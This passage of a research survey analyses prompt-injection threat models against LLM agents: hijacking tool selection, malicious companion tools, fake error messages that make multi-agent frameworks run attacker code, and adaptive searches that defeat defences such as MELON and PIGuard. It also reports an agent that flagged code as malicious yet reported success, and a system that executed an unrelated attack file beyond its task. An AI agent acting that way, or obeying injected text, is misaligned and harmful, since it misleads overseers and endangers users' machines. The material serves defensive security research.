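The attack does need the right type of task. When Shi and colleagues tried a tool written for one task on 900 requests about the nine others, the model never chose the text-only version and chose the gradient version once (0.11%). A tool supplier can meet this requirement more easily than the attacker in the mailbox example, who has to guess what one employee will ask. The supplier can pick a common task and wait for anyone using a library containing the tool to ask for it.

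### Systems of several agents

A multi-agent system divides a task among agents with different tools. One may browse the web, another may read files, and a third may write and run code. In many designs, another agent, the orchestrator, reads their reports and decides which one acts next. This orchestration is another part of the framework that an attacker may or may not understand.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They planted fake error messages in web pages or files. The agent that reads such a message repeats the supposed error in its own report. The orchestrator treats the report as trustworthy and gives the next step to an agent that can run code. Computer scientists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a component uses its legitimate authority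 on behalf of someone who has none. The goal in most trials was to run a program that gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

In the threat model of Triedman and colleagues, the attacker controls a web page or, in a stronger version, a file already on the user's device. He can't prompt the system directly, and all the agents are honest. Triedman and colleagues don't state what he knows about the orchestration, but their experiments show that he knows a good deal. They varied the planted instructions slightly for each orchestrator, so their attacker knows which one he faces. They also changed the frameworks' default settings as little as possible. Anyone can download the same software with the same defaults, so an attacker can practise on an almost exact copy. A company that had written its own agents or prompts would be a less familiar target.

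The next table gives results for the two models that ran in every framework. Each figure is based on 60 trials, ten for each combination of three error message styles and two wordings of the user's request.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o, web page | GPT-4o, local file | GPT-4o mini, web page | GPT-4o mini, local file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 97% | 88% | 35% |
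| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 95% | 98% | 70% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 87% | 100% | 68% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 68% | 43% | 48% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 8% | 88% | 0% |

The AutoGen results contain a mistake. Alongside the individual figures, Triedman and colleagues print an average over four models for each attack. For all three AutoGen orchestrators, the average printed for the web page equals the mean of the individual figures for the local file, and vice versa, so either the averages or the individual figures were swapped. The paper's summary says that web pages succeed 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the orchestrator. If the averages were swapped, the upper end of that range should be 77%.

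Of the three AutoGen orchestrators, Magentic-One keeps a ledger of the task, Selector chooses the next agent without one, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. With GPT-4o, they differ by 15 points on one attack and 10 on the other, which is not much more than chance would produce with 60 trials each. On this evidence, an attacker who knew that the target ran AutoGen would gain little from learning which orchestrator it used.

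The differences between frameworks are larger, especially for MetaGPT, where GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 90% of the web trials and 8% of the file trials. Suppose an attacker knows that his target uses GPT-4o, considers the five orchestrators equally likely, and can deliver either a web page or a file. By the table's figures, always using a web page succeeds 70% of the time and always using a file 71%. If he knew the orchestrator and chose the better route for it, he would succeed 87% of the time, about 16 points more than without that knowledge. But if the AutoGen columns are swapped, always using a web page succeeds 86% of the time, and knowing the orchestrator adds only one point. Neither calculation includes whatever the attacker gains by adapting his instructions to each orchestrator, because no experiment used the same instructions throughout.

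Triedman and colleagues also tried three injection templates from earlier research, which succeeded in at most 1% of trials on the orchestrators for which they report a result. The new attack differs from the old ones in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one fact helps the attacker. The new texts exploit the way all three frameworks respond to an error report, which is to try another way to finish the job. As with ToolHijacker's two-step selection, the attacker gains from knowing a general design, which he can learn from the documentation of any such framework.

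"Knowledge of the model" is also ambiguous when a system has several agents. In Triedman and colleagues' tests of Crew AI, the file attack succeeded in 70% of trials when GPT-4o ran the orchestrator and GPT-4o mini ran the agents under it, but in 30% when the two models were swapped. An attacker who knew only that a company used both models would not know which arrangement it had. A threat model for a multi-agent system therefore has to specify which agent's model the attacker knows.

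A multi-agent system can run malicious code even when one of its agents has identified it as malicious. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent did so and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the attacker would not have needed to guess the user's request. The user had asked only about a harmless file, but after finishing that task the system looked through the rest of the directory, found one of the attack files and executed it.

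### Public code and public schemas

The tools are often public too. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) examined tools from the repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents. Anyone can read both a tool's schema and the code that implements it in these repositories.

Li, Cui and colleagues represent a tool as *t* = (*d*, *f*, *arg*), where *d* is its description, *f* its implementation and *arg* its arguments. In their model, the agent selects tools from their descriptions and the conversation so far. A malicious tool achieves its first aim if the agent is more likely to select its usual tools together with the malicious one than to select the usual tools alone. The attacker can therefore write a tool that seems to belong with a popular one, without having to replace it.

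The main example is a popular LangChain tool that searches YouTube. Its input is a comma-separated list, with the search terms first and the number of videos second. The attacker publishes a helper tool that claims to prepare such lists, and an agent that is about to search YouTube calls it first. The helper does prepare the list, but it can also change the search terms or send them to the attacker. To design the helper, the attacker needs the YouTube tool's name and input format, which are both in the repository.

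Li, Cui and colleagues automated this process in a program called Chord. Given a published tool, it generates malicious companions and tests them with agents running tasks that suit the tool. At least 75% of the 66 tools they tested were open to hijacking, meaning that a malicious tool could insert itself into the agent's sequence of steps. Of these, 72% also allowed the malicious tool to collect data and 68% allowed it to corrupt results, so each of these attacks worked on roughly half of the 66. These figures can't be compared with ToolHijacker's success rates, which are shares of requests rather than tools.

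Chord also shows that an outsider can easily get feedback on an attack. Because the frameworks and tools are public, he can run as many trials as he likes against a copy of the agent on his own computer, where no victim sees the failures. The copy differs from the real agent in its model, prompts and other installed tools, but the tool he wants to exploit is identical.

ToolHijacker therefore assumes less knowledge than an attacker could have against an agent built from public tools, since its attacker cannot read any of the target's tool descriptions. A repository doesn't list the tools that a particular company has installed, but an attacker can sometimes narrow them down. LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole toolkits instead of single tools, and its Gmail toolkit has five tools. If the assistant in the mailbox example runs on LangChain and the attacker finds out that it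 sends Gmail messages, he can reasonably guess that it has the other four tools too. He still cannot see tools that the company wrote for its own use.

### What takes a place in the supply chain

An outsider can learn an agent's general design from documentation and can find an open-source framework's default prompts, orchestrators and tool schemas in its code. Preparing an attack can also take little compute. The text-only version of ToolHijacker took about 19 queries to a language model for each malicious description, and the gradient version took about eight hours on one GPU.

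Reading code won't reveal the company's own system prompt, private tools, database records or choice of components. An insider or a supplier may know some of them, and several of the attacks in Agent Security Bench require an attacker who can also change them. A freelancer who writes a company's system prompt knows its text, but someone who supplies one tool can't see it, so a threat model that gives an attacker "supply-chain access" should name the component he supplies.

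An attacker can easily offer a tool. According to Li, Cui and colleagues, some platforms, including Hugging Face, let developers publish tools without vetting, and others just link to third-party code. A malicious tool can also arrive in a bundle that a developer imports for other reasons. If a platform does review tools, the attacker can load the harmful description from his own server after the review. People may also miss malicious tools even when they are looking for them. Shi and colleagues asked six people to find seven malicious tools in collections of 200, 400 and 600. The participants missed at least five of the seven (71%) and wrongly flagged between 5.6% and 30% of the harmless tools. The sample is too small to show how well professional reviewers would do.

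Getting a particular company to install the tool is harder, and none of these studies measured how often that would happen. The success rates therefore overstate the risk to a deployed agent by an unknown factor, as with AgentDojo.

If the company does install the tool, the attacker can use it to get much of the knowledge an outsider lacks. An agent passes parts of the user's request to a tool as arguments, and Li, Cui and colleagues found that malicious tools could collect names, addresses and medical searches that other tools had handled. In the YouTube example, the helper sends each search to the attacker's server, which can return altered terms for a chosen political candidate and correct ones for everyone else. The attacker also learns from the incoming searches that an agent has called his tool. He doesn't have to guess the user's task when he writes the attack, because he can learn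 it through the tool while the agent is working.

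## Twelve defences retested by attackers who knew them

Developers often test an agent's defences, such as a filter that removes suspicious text from incoming mail, with a static attack, a fixed text that they reuse without change. This shows how a defence copes with people who copy old texts, but not how it copes with an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs an attack to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with stronger, adaptive attacks. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but in the retests, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

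### The defences and the tests

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool's output, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimized to resist jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate programs that classify text as safe or unsafe.

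Data Sentinel and MELON each rely on a hidden check that their designers assume the attacker knows nothing about. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. It flags any tool call that the agent makes in both runs, because that call probably came from injected text rather than from the user.

Nasr and colleagues largely followed each developer's own test procedure, so the 12 results measure different things. RPO and Circuit Breakers are designed to stop jailbreaks rather than injections. The StruQ test counts an attack as successful if the model prints a set phrase, and the Data Sentinel test checks whether the model performs the wrong classification task. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo only for the other eight defences. They warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, and say they did not aim to rank the defences.

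### What the attackers had

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access to the target model: white-box (including gradients), black-box with output probabilities, and black-box with text only. Only one attack used gradients, and it succeeded against RPO 96% of the time. Another attack on RPO, which used the model's output and probabilities, reached 98%, so full access gave no visible advantage against RPO.

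At every level, the attacker has ample computing power, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence can be beaten at all, not how much effort it takes. They accept that a defence can count as secure if breaking it would need more computation than current technology can deliver, as in cryptography, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

The attackers also knew the user's task and got feedback from the defended system, neither of which the access levels cover. In every attack, a program or a person proposed a text, saw how the system responded, and revised it. On AgentDojo, the program could test up to 800 texts on each case and saw the agent's output each time. When the defence was a filter, the program also received the filter's verdict and confidence score. The attacker in the mailbox example would see none of this.

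Not all of these attackers were given a description of the defence they faced. The program that attacked StruQ, Data Sentinel and the jailbreak defences received the methods section of each defence's paper. For the AgentDojo search, Nasr and colleagues report giving the program a description of the defence only for MELON.

### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo tests used 80 cases from the Slack, Travel and Workspace environments. The next table compares the benchmark's standard template with the search. "User tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finished when it was not under attack.

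| Defence | Template, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
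| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The search succeeds in a case if any of its 800 texts works, so its columns are a form of Success@800, while the template gets one text. Part of the difference therefore comes from extra attempts. (The Protect AI row leaves out some goals that the filter makes impossible by deleting the data the attacker wants.)

For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and the search more than 95%. The 1% was measured with Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, and it mostly reflects the model. Even without Spotlighting, the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has no such training, Spotlighting lowered the static attack's success rate by just two percentage points, so it was a weak defence even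 against that attack.

The search succeeded in at least 95% of cases against both prompting defences on three of the four models. On GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 47% of cases against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini by 28 points, or about 22 of the 80 cases, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. The drop is larger than sampling error would normally produce, but the researchers note that results vary a good deal between runs of the search. They believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini.

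Static tests can also be misleading, as the results on GPT-5 Mini show. The template never succeeded on this model, with or without a defence, so even a useless filter would have appeared to stop every attack. The search succeeded in 75% of the undefended cases.

### Five hundred people without the manual

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user's request with an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Participants saw both, wrote a text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and learned whether they had succeeded. They did not know whether a defence was running, and the organisers replaced the model's name with a pseudonym. According to the organisers, every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

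Individual submissions rarely worked. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. For five defences, the organisers ran the same challenges with and without the defence on six models each. The success rate per submission was higher with the defence in 17 of the 30 comparisons. MELON was the clearest exception, with a lower rate in five of its six comparisons. The defences probably did not help the attackers, because participants put more effort into some challenges than others, and the scoring rewarded short texts, which gave anyone with a working text a reason to submit trimmed versions of it.

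People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69%. The human result pools attempts by up to several hundred people. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. A company worried about one determined attacker would learn more from these individual results than from the pooled one. The pooled result is more useful to a company whose product attracts thousands of curious users.

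### AttriGuard's two attackers

AttriGuard (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a defence that reruns each step of an agent's work with outside text that another model has rewritten so that it no longer reads as a command. If the agent still proposes an equivalent tool call, AttriGuard treats the call as serving the user's request and allows it. Otherwise it blocks the call.

The paper defines two attackers. The "realistic" attacker knows nothing about the agent's architecture, its defences or the user's specific task, and cannot watch the agent run, so he has to write texts that work across many tasks and systems. The "adaptive" attacker knows the whole system, the defence and the exact task, and sees the agent's inputs and outputs, including how the defence reacts. The paper considers this second attacker unlikely in practice and includes him as a stress test.

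Four fixed templates represent the realistic attacker. On 882 AgentDojo cases, none of them succeeded against AttriGuard with either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Without a defence, the best template succeeded in 33% of cases on Gemini and 22% on Llama.

Two of the templates give the realistic attacker information that, by definition, he should not have. The benchmark's standard template contains the user's and the model's names, and a longer version adds details of the agent's tools. The tool details did not help on the larger undefended models, where attack success went from 33.0% to 32.9% on Gemini and from 22.1% to 18.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. They did help on the much smaller Llama 3 8B, where success rose from 10.9% to 17.1% in the Banking and Slack environments.

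He and colleagues represented the adaptive attacker with a modified version of Nasr and colleagues' search program. They gave the program a description of the defence and the defence's internal signals, and allowed it 200 attempts on each of 61 randomly chosen cases.

| Defence | Model | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 29.5% |
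| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.6% |
| PIGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 41.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 9.8% |

AttriGuard's figures correspond to four and six successes out of 61, so the true rates could plausibly be as high as about 16% and 20%. The test also used a stricter setting than the static test, rewriting the outside text more heavily, so it does not show how the default setting would perform. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes on Gemini. All the successful attacks tried to get the agent to visit a certain website, which an agent can easily mistake for a helpful step in the user's task.

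The modified search beat MetaSecAlign in 24.6% of cases, whereas the original search had beaten it in 96%. The original search's larger limit of 800 attempts cannot explain most of this gap, because half of its successes came within 37 attempts. The two teams used different cases and may not have set up the attack equally well. If the modified search is simply weaker, AttriGuard's 6.6% may also understate what a better attacker could do. A low success rate for an adaptive attack shows only that this particular attack mostly failed. Nasr and colleagues likewise note that such tests can break a defence but cannot prove it secure.

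AttriGuard's perfect record against static attacks also didn't hold on Agent Security Bench, where the four templates succeeded in 15% to 59% of cases, depending on the model and template. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to the benchmark, which counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it.

### An attacker with no prior knowledge

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the opposite assumption to Nasr and colleagues. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, the attacker knows nothing about the agent, including its architecture and model, and can only place text in the data the agent reads. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that real attackers usually have little computing power or knowledge of the target, so fixed templates are their most practical choice.

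The templates were tested against ten versions of nine defences on three benchmarks, mostly with GPT-4o. Averaged over the benchmarks, they succeeded in less than 10% of cases against nine of the ten versions, and in 12% against the tenth, MetaSecAlign on a small Llama model. Against undefended GPT-4o, they succeeded in 24%. Only Progent, running on hand-written security policies, stopped every attack it faced.

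Ji and colleagues say static tests probably overestimate how robust the defences are, and they designed attacks that drop the assumption that the attacker knows nothing. One uses the user's request to disguise the attacker's goal as part of the same job. On AgentDojo, it raised the success rate against four defences from 0.5–1.1% to 1.9–3.4%. For another attack, they hand-wrote text to suit the prompts of the language models that do the checking in two defences. Success rose from 2.1% to 5.4% against Task Shield and from 0.9% to 4.5% against MELON.

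The paper emphasises that these attacks multiplied the success rate by two to five, but the absolute increase was only one to four percentage points. Knowing the user's request or the defence's prompts therefore helped only a little when the attacker did not revise the text after seeing it fail. The researchers describe both attacks as simple demonstrations and expect better ones to do more damage.

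MELON appears in all three papers, so its results give some idea of which advantages matter most.

| Study | Model | What the attacker had | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-4o | Fixed templates | 0.2% |
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-4o | Hand-written text suited to MELON's prompts | 4.5% |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fixed template | 0% |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Defence, task and feedback, 200 attempts | 82% |
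| Nasr and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Fixed template | 23% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Feedback, up to 800 attempts, no account of the defence | 76% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | The same, plus full knowledge of MELON's paper and code | 95% |

The three Llama results come closest to separating the effect of knowing the defence from the effect of feedback. Searching with feedback raised the success rate by 53 percentage points, and full knowledge of MELON added another 19. With 80 cases, the margin of error on the 19 points is about ten. Knowing this defence therefore helped, but trying many texts and watching the results helped more. The GPT-4o results fit that pattern, since the attacker who knew MELON's prompts but did not revise his text rarely succeeded. They are weaker evidence because they come from a different model and a cruder attack.

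### Worst case or realistic case

Researchers disagree about which attacker a test should assume. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence must survive an attacker who knows how it works. Like Hofer and colleagues, they appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle. A defence is hard to keep secret. MELON, for example, depends on the attacker not knowing the neutral request used in its second run, but anyone can read about the method in the published paper.

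Others argue that worst-case tests do not measure risk, because real attackers use easier methods. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a paper on machine-learning security by Apruzzese and colleagues, takes this position. Ji and colleagues use the same reasoning to justify testing with templates, and He and colleagues use it when they call their adaptive attacker unlikely.

Separating the two questions resolves much of this disagreement. Let *s*<sub>*a*</sub> be the success rate of attackers of type *a* against a defence, and *w*<sub>*a*</sub> the share of attacks that come from that type. A worst-case test is meant to find the largest *s*<sub>*a*</sub>. The risk per attack is the average Σ *w*<sub>*a*</sub>*s*<sub>*a*</sub>, which cannot exceed that maximum and may be far below it.

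Suppose MELON on Llama faces only two types of attacker. One uses the fixed template and succeeds 23% of the time, and the other has full knowledge and feedback and succeeds 95% of the time. The average success rate is 23.7% if informed attackers make 1% of the attacks and 59% if they make half. The worst-case result is 95% in both cases. A developer can use the worst-case result to judge whether the defence is reliable against a capable and determined attacker, but estimating losses also requires knowing what share of attacks comes from each type, which none of the three papers measures.

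Each side accepts part of the other's case. Nasr and colleagues say filters can still be useful against unsophisticated attacks as part of a broader defence. Ji and colleagues went beyond their own assumption that the attacker has no knowledge, and He and colleagues tested an attacker they consider unlikely.

Static and adaptive tests still conflict when a developer has to choose a defence. In the static tests by He and colleagues on Gemini, attacks succeeded least often against MELON (0.3% on average) among the three rival defences they later attacked adaptively, followed by PromptArmor (0.5%) and PIGuard (0.9%). Under the adaptive attack, MELON failed most often, so a developer who trusted the static tests would pick the worst of the three against a capable attacker.

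In CaMeL, a model plans the agent's actions from the user's request before reading any outside text. This design stopped all the templates in the same tests, but the agent completed only 38% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 54% under MELON and 58% with no defence. Someone worried only about templates would probably prefer MELON. Nasr and colleagues left designs like CaMeL out of their retest because outside text cannot change the plan in most of the chosen scenarios, so the attacks would be bound to fail. Knowing such a design helps an attacker little unless the implementation has a gap. Ji and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL that let injected text reach the planning model through an error message.

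The two sides also disagree about which attacks take little effort. The competition's participants did not compute gradients, and neither did the search program on AgentDojo. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the search's successes came within 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence. Someone with an account on a commercial assistant could make that many attempts in an afternoon. Even if real attackers avoid gradients, that is no longer a reason to test only with old templates, since trying a few dozen new texts takes neither special skill nor much computing power. He and colleagues suspect that recent models resist the best-known templates because they saw them in training. If so, a static test can underestimate even an attacker who makes little effort and just asks a language model for a new text.

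The worst-case tests have a weakness too, because they also gave attackers the user's exact request and a view of the agent at work, which Kerckhoffs's principle does little to justify. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defence in full but not the user's request, although a stranger with an account on the same assistant would often be in that position.

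## Varying model access and task knowledge separately

The adaptive attackers who broke most of the 12 defences knew the user's request and could watch the agent respond, so their results don't show how much either advantage helped by itself. Hofer and colleagues came closer to separating such advantages in an experiment on undefended agents. They gave every attacker full knowledge of the framework and varied access to the language model separately from knowledge of the task.

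A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker gets only text from the model. Either may know the exact case, meaning the user's request and the data in the environment, or only a set of similar cases. Hofer and colleagues call an attack written for a known case "single-task". A "task-universal" attack is one text prepared on several cases to work on cases the attacker has not seen.

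### One case or a sum over several

Both kinds of attack can be written as a search for the best text. In slightly simplified notation, let *x* be everything in the agent's input that the attacker does not write, such as the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions. Let *a* be the attacker's text, *C*(*x*, *a*) the complete input with that text in place, for example inside an email, and *y* an output that would serve the attacker. The single-task attacker looks for the *a* that maximizes

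*P*(*y* | *C*(*x*, *a*)),

the probability that the model produces *y* when it reads the complete input. Since *x* includes the user's request, he cannot evaluate this expression without knowing the request.

The task-universal attacker has *k* practice cases, each with its own input and its own target output. He looks for a single *a* that maximizes the sum

*P*(*y*<sub>1</sub> | *C*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *a*)) + … + *P*(*y*<sub>*k*</sub> | *C*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>, *a*)).

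Dividing this sum by *k* gives the expected success rate of an attacker who considers the *k* cases equally likely. Suppose the attacker in the mailbox example expects one of five requests. One text would succeed 90% of the time if the employee asks about the invoice and 10% of the time for each of the other four requests, so its sum is 1.3. A second text would succeed 40% of the time for each of the five requests, so its sum is 2.0. The attacker should send the second text unless he has good reason to expect the invoice request.

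If both attackers could find the best possible text, the single-task attacker would never do worse, because he could always use the shared text. Real searches fall well short of that, so the measured success rates depend on both what the attacker knows and how well each search works.

### What each search needs

Hofer and colleagues adapted two methods from jailbreaking research. The gradient method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), surrounds the attacker's goal with 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) and improves them over 800 steps. At each step, it uses gradients to propose 256 replacements and keeps the one that makes the desired output most probable. To run GCG, the attacker needs the model's weights and the complete input. The tokens it produces are mostly gibberish.

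The black-box method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses a language model to write the injections. GPT-5 proposes several texts, the target agent reads them, and a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, scores the agent's replies from 1 to 10. GPT-5 then revises the highest-scoring texts. The attacker doesn't need the target model's weights but must be able to run the agent and see what it does. TAP's settings allow roughly a hundred candidate texts per run, compared with 204,800 for the gradient method.

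The test set had 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, 20 from each of AgentDojo's four environments. Hofer and colleagues ran the universal searches on 18 pairs from Workspace, Banking and Slack, and held out Travel entirely. They tested each pair with the texts from four searches, six times per text, which gives 1,920 trials per condition. But in the universal condition, those trials use only four texts for each target model, because each search produces one text for all 80 pairs.

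### Weights were worth less than a good writer

The next table gives attack success rates per trial on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and on GPT-5. GPT-5's weights are not public, so the gradient attacks on it reused texts prepared on open-weight models.

| Search method | Qwen3-4B, exact task | Qwen3-4B, universal | GPT-5, exact task | GPT-5, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, GPT-5 as writer | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
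| Black-box, GPT-5 mini as writer | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Gradient | 23.0% | 24.1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

With GPT-5 as the writer, the black-box search succeeded almost twice as often on Qwen3-4B as the gradient method did. The 21-point gap is between two search methods, one of which had GPT-5's help, so it doesn't show that the weights are useless to an attacker. An attacker who has the weights can also use the black-box method, because he can run the model on his own computer, send it inputs and read its text. He therefore succeeds at least 44.6% of the time on a known task, and perhaps more if he combines the methods, which Hofer and colleagues did not try.

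*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) also tested the black-box search with a weaker writer, GPT-5 mini. The search still beat the gradient method on known tasks, but in the universal condition it succeeded in 10.7% of trials, against 24.1% for the gradient method. That was no better than a bare statement of the attacker's goal, which succeeded in 11.2% of trials on the same 80 pairs. A researcher who had used only the weaker writer would have concluded that the weights were valuable to an attacker who doesn't know the task.

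Hofer and colleagues also replaced the gradients with random proposals, in a smaller test on Slack and Workspace. The random version succeeded in about 33% of trials and the gradient version in about 25%, so gradients evidently added little. However, only the way of proposing replacements changed. The program still kept the candidate that made the desired output most probable, so an attacker who saw only text, without probabilities, could not have run it. The test therefore gives little evidence about the value of seeing probabilities, which some commercial services provide and which lies between the two levels of access in the study.

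An attacker who has the weights can also practice privately and at little cost. They could hardly send 200,000 trial texts to a commercial service without attracting attention, but they can test that many on a rented graphics processor. On such hardware, a single-task search took about 1.5 hours with gradients and 0.6 hours with the black-box method. The universal versions took 21.9 and 2.4 hours, respectively.

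### The domain mattered more than the request

With GPT-5 as the writer, knowing the exact task made no visible difference to the success rate per trial. The universal attack did better than the single-task attack by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.2 points on GPT-5. In the qualitative results for Qwen3-4B, texts that claimed an administrator's authority and told the agent to drop its current work often succeeded on the first attempt. Such texts don't refer to the user's request, which may explain why knowing the task helped so little on that model.

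GPT-5 usually ignored texts of that kind. It also often asked for more details before acting, which stopped the attack. The attacks that worked presented the attacker's goal as part of the job. One disguised payment details as part of a bill that the user wanted paid, and another presented deleting a file as a step the calendar required before accepting a new event. To write such a text, an attacker needs to know what sort of documents and tools the agent handles, but not necessarily how the user phrased the request.

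The single-task and universal attacks on GPT-5 had similar success rates per trial, but the universal attack worked on more cases. Its Success@4 was 30%, or roughly 24 of 80 cases, compared with about 14%, or roughly 11 cases, for the single-task attack. On the cases where each attack worked at all, the single-task attack succeeded in about a third of the trials and the universal attack in about a sixth. Hofer and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between coverage and reliability.

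The search is the more likely cause of the reduced coverage. Knowing the task cannot itself have reduced it, because the single-task attacker was free to use a general text. Hofer and colleagues suggest that preparing a text on many tasks keeps the search from settling on a poor solution. Errors by the model that scored the replies may also have contributed. Only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it scored as successful had actually succeeded. A single-task search relied on its score for one case, while a universal search averaged its scores over 18, so one wrong score should have had less effect.

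On GPT-5, the universal attack held up or improved on new combinations of tasks from Workspace, Banking and Slack, but it never succeeded in Travel, the held-out environment. All of its successes on GPT-5 therefore came from the other 60 cases, where its success rate was about 6.3% and its Success@4 about 40%. On Qwen3-4B, its success rate fell only slightly in Travel. The average success rate there across the two models was about 21%, so the rate on Qwen3-4B must have been about 42%, since the rate on GPT-5 was zero.

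For GPT-5, this suggests that an attacker needs to know the domain but not the exact request. The attacker in the mailbox example would then be fairly well placed. He can't see what the employee will ask, but he knows that the assistant handles email and can invent typical requests to practise on. The same evidence suggests that a developer gains little protection from outsiders being unable to see each request. These conclusions apply only to the wording of an attack, because AgentDojo ensures that the agent reads the attack.

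The evidence that the domain matters is also weak. Travel was already one of the harder environments on Qwen3-4B, where a bare instruction almost never worked. Hofer and colleagues do not give a separate single-task result for GPT-5 in Travel. If that result was also near zero, the universal attack failed there because the environment is difficult, not because the attacker had never practised in it. All the universal results on GPT-5 also come from just four texts, and a fifth might have worked in Travel.

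The universal attacker also knew more than his description implies. Some of his test cases were also practice cases. If all the practice tasks came from the test set, all 18 practice pairs were among the 80 test cases, and another 30 shared either the user task or the goal with a practice pair. Only 12 would have paired a new user task with a new goal in a familiar environment. In the familiar environments, the practice and test cases also used the same invented mailbox, bank account or message history. Some of the attacker's goals referred to a file by its number, which an outsider could not know. To measure what an outsider loses by not knowing the data, an experiment would have to change the data between practice and testing while keeping the domain the same.

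### A stronger writer can replace task knowledge

How much knowing the task helped depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. When GPT-5 mini wrote them, the single-task attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded 36.6% of the time and the universal attack 10.7%. When GPT-5 wrote them, this difference disappeared. Against GPT-5 as the target, GPT-5 mini succeeded 2.8% of the time when it knew the exact task and 0.4% when it didn't, while GPT-5 did equally well whether or not it knew the task.

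Hofer and colleagues conclude that a universal attack demands more of the model that writes it, which has to find a pattern that works across tasks. GPT-5 mini tended to find narrow solutions to single cases. An attacker with a weak model would therefore benefit from finding out what the user will ask, while one with a strong model may not need to. Threat models that mention the attacker's resources normally list computing power, but in these experiments the choice of writing model changed the success rate of universal attacks by a factor of four on one target and nearly 12 on the other.

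Commercial models may refuse to write injections, so some of this difference reflects refusals as well as ability. In an early version of the experiment, about 47% of GPT-5 mini's final outputs were empty or contained a refusal. The share fell to 23% after Hofer and colleagues reworded the model's instructions and changed the scoring. GPT-5 refused less often. An equally capable model that never refused might have done better than GPT-5 mini, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of ability.

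### What the attacker sees between attempts

Hofer and colleagues' "black-box" attacker has no access to the inside of the language model, but in single-task mode the writer receives the conversation up to the injection, including the system prompt and the user's request. After each attempt, it also receives the agent's full reply, every tool call and a score. In the mailbox example, the attacker could see this information only on a practice copy of the assistant. Someone who plants text in a web page sees none of it on the real system, unless the agent does something they can observe from outside.

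Other work from 2026 withholds some of this information, though usually while granting something else.

| Work | Does the attacker know the user's request? | What he sees after a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues, single-task | Yes | Full reply, tool calls and a score |
| Hofer and colleagues, universal | Only for the practice cases | Average score and success rate over the practice cases |
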